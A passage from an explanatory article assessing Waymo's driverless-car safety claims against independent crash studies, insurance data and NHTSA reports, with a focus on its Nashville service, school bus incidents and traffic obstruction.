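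Waymo chose the method and wrote much of the research behind it. The company publishes the data so that others can reproduce the results, and journals have peer-reviewed the main papers. But peer reviewers do not usually investigate crashes, so an outside study is a better check.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, published a study of Waymo's crashes in July. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers excluded minor bumps by counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28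 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The institute found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82 per cent. Results varied more between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and slightly more crashes in Austin, where the sample was small. A new city can therefore look worse than average at first, either by chance or because its streets are harder to drive.

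The institute's study is not fully independent of Waymo, since it relies on crash reports that companies file. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* warns that these data may be incomplete or unverified. Insurance claims help because claimants have their own reasons to file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, summarises a claims study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92 per cent lower. The reinsurer Swiss Re led that study, but Waymo collaborated on it.

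Waymo also emphasises the outcomes where it does best. In June 2025 it redesigned its safety page to focus on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). An earlier Waymo study, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes but 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. The emphasis is defensible because injuries matter more than dents and police records of minor crashes are patchy, but the "95 per cent fewer" figure does not apply to crashes in general.

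### Whether the average driver is the right comparison

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding, and Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that it is far too low a standard. Part of Waymo's advantage could also come from its cars being newer. The insurance study tested this by comparing Waymo only with newer human-driven cars, and the reductions were barely different, at 86 per cent for property damage and 90 per cent for injury claims.

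Drunk and distracted drivers are harder to remove from the comparison, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and alert. There is also no public crash rate for taxi or ride-hailing drivers. The human average is the right benchmark for what happens when Waymo's cars replace a typical mix of human driving, but a Lyft customer in Nashville can't use it to judge whether accepting a Waymo is safer than waiting for a professional driver.

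Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because nobody inside an empty Waymo can get hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. On empty cars, Waymo rightly points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82 per cent less frequent than for human drivers, so empty seats cannot explain most of the difference.

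The evidence is thinnest on deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a reliable one. A raw count would be of little use because it can include crashes that Waymo did not cause. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of cars at a traffic light and killed a person in one of them. Highways News' *San Francisco* reports that an empty Waymo was in the line and was "entirely blameless", but the crash should still be counted as one of Waymo's under the company's own rules.

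Waymo instead offers simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest the software could save lives, but Waymo ran the tests itself and based them on past crashes.

### What a spotless record in Nashville could prove

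Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars on millions of miles of data, not on a viral video. By that standard, it is too early to judge the Nashville service. Waymo's safety page gives no mileage for the city.

If 25 cars each drove 150 miles a day for 60 days, they would cover 225,000 miles. A fleet of 300 cars driving the same daily distance for a year would cover 16.4 million miles. The table applies the published rates from the other five cities to these distances.

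| | 25 cars for 60 days | 300 cars for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 225,000 | 16.4 million |
| Serious-injury crashes expected at the human rate | 0.05 | 3.4 |
| Chance of having none at the human rate | 95% | 3% |
| Injury crashes of any severity expected at the human rate | 0.8 | 62 |
| Injury crashes of any severity expected at Waymo's rate | 0.2 | 11 |

Two months without a serious injury would prove almost nothing, because average human drivers would manage the same 19 times out of 20. A year without one, with 300 cars, would be fairly good evidence that the cars were safer than average human drivers. It would not confirm the 95 per cent figure, because a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers could also get through the year by luck. Confirming that figure would take about 285 million miles, or 17 years, without a serious injury.

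Human drivers in Nashville could also have a different crash rate from those in Phoenix. At Phoenix's rate, 300 human-driven cars would have about a one in five chance of going a year without a serious-injury crash.

Counting injury crashes of any severity would give an answer much sooner. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference between 11 such crashes in a year and 62. If Waymo has a few hundred cars in Nashville, it could publish a useful local comparison on this measure by the end of 2027.

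### The Nashville crash reports

At least six Waymo crashes in Nashville appear in NHTSA reports from January to June 2026. The number comes from Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, an unofficial index that includes only reports it can match to vehicles on its lists, so the total may be higher. Nobody reported an injury in any of the six.

| Month | At the wheel | What the Waymo was doing | What happened |
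|---|---|---|---|
| January | Test driver | Stopping for a red light | It and an SUV collided, and the SUV's airbags deployed |
| February | Nobody | Crossing a junction | An SUV ran a stop sign and hit its side |
| April | Nobody | Waiting at a red light | A pickup reversed into it |
| May | Nobody | Waiting as the light turned green | A van reversed into it |
| May | Test driver | Standing on an interstate | A heavy truck reversed into it |
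| June | Nobody | Parked | A van scraped its side |

The February crash is the only one in which the Waymo was clearly moving at impact. But only the SUV had a stop sign, according to Platform Aeronaut's copy of the crash record. A vehicle needed towing after the June crash, according to the same site.

Three of the six crashes involved someone reversing into a stationary Waymo. The van in May had its left indicator on when it backed up (Platform Aeronaut). On the interstate, the test driver took manual control as the truck reversed, but the truck still hit the car (Platform Aeronaut). A human driver might sound the horn or back away in these situations. There is no mention in the published narratives of whether the driverless cars tried either.

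Waymo wrote all six accounts and has an obvious interest in how they read, but a pattern of other drivers hitting stopped Waymos fits the wider evidence. The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human-driven cars did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often.

None of the six crashes would count towards Waymo's headline figures. Two involved a car with a test driver, one involved a legally parked car, a type of crash the method leaves out, and the other three caused no reported injury or airbag deployment. More crashes like these in Nashville would therefore not change the percentages Waymo advertises there.

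### School buses

When a school bus stops to let children off, other drivers must stop because a child may step into the road. A car could pass 100 stopped buses without a crash if no child stepped out, so crash rates don't reflect this failure until someone is hurt.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after footage showed a Waymo going around a bus that was unloading children in Atlanta. TechSpot reported that the car crossed in front of the bus from its right side and then turned left around it. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo recalled the software that December, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability.

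Even after the recall, a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, according to *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB, which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, lists its investigation as ongoing. The incident appears to be the one in which a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

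These incidents matter in Nashville because Waymo's cars there use the same software, and one resident's complaint in April also concerned a school bus. The failures are consistent with the injury figures, since a system can be much better than people at avoiding collisions and still break a rule most drivers know well. But the rule protects children from a rare and very serious kind of crash, and Waymo does not publish how often its cars break it.

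A collision near a school in Santa Monica, California, does enter the crash record. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. In Waymo's comparison, such a crash counts as one of seven pedestrian injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 93.

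### Blocked streets and extra traffic

A Waymo can also hold up a street without hitting anything, as several did around Broadway in the spring. The crash records don't count this, even if the car blocks an ambulance or closes a lane. Waymo points out that a crash does count if one of its cars stops unexpectedly and someone runs into it. But if another driver swerves around the Waymo and hits a third car, the records omit the crash because nothing touched the Waymo. Driving into floodwater, the fault behind the May recall, counts only if someone is hurt or an airbag deploys.

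Judging how much the cars obstruct traffic would take a different measure, such as minutes of blocked traffic per thousand trips, which no one publishes for Nashville. A car can block a crosswalk without being likely to injure anyone, so a low injury rate doesn't answer complaints about blocked crosswalks.

Robotaxis could add to traffic even if they crash less, because they also drive empty between riders. If nearly half of their miles are empty, as Hubbard found in California, replacing one mile in a resident's own car takes about 1.9 miles of Waymo driving. At Waymo's published rates, injury crashes would still fall by about 66 per cent for the same trips, even with the extra miles.

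Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent before its cars caused a net increase in crashes, and it cites studies in which shared driverless cars reduce traffic. The first claim depends on what the rides replace. Where they replace human driving, Waymo's cars could drive more than five times as far as the human drivers they replace before injury crashes rose. But a ride taken instead of walking, or instead of catching a bus that was running anyway, replaces no driving, so it adds traffic and a small risk of a crash.
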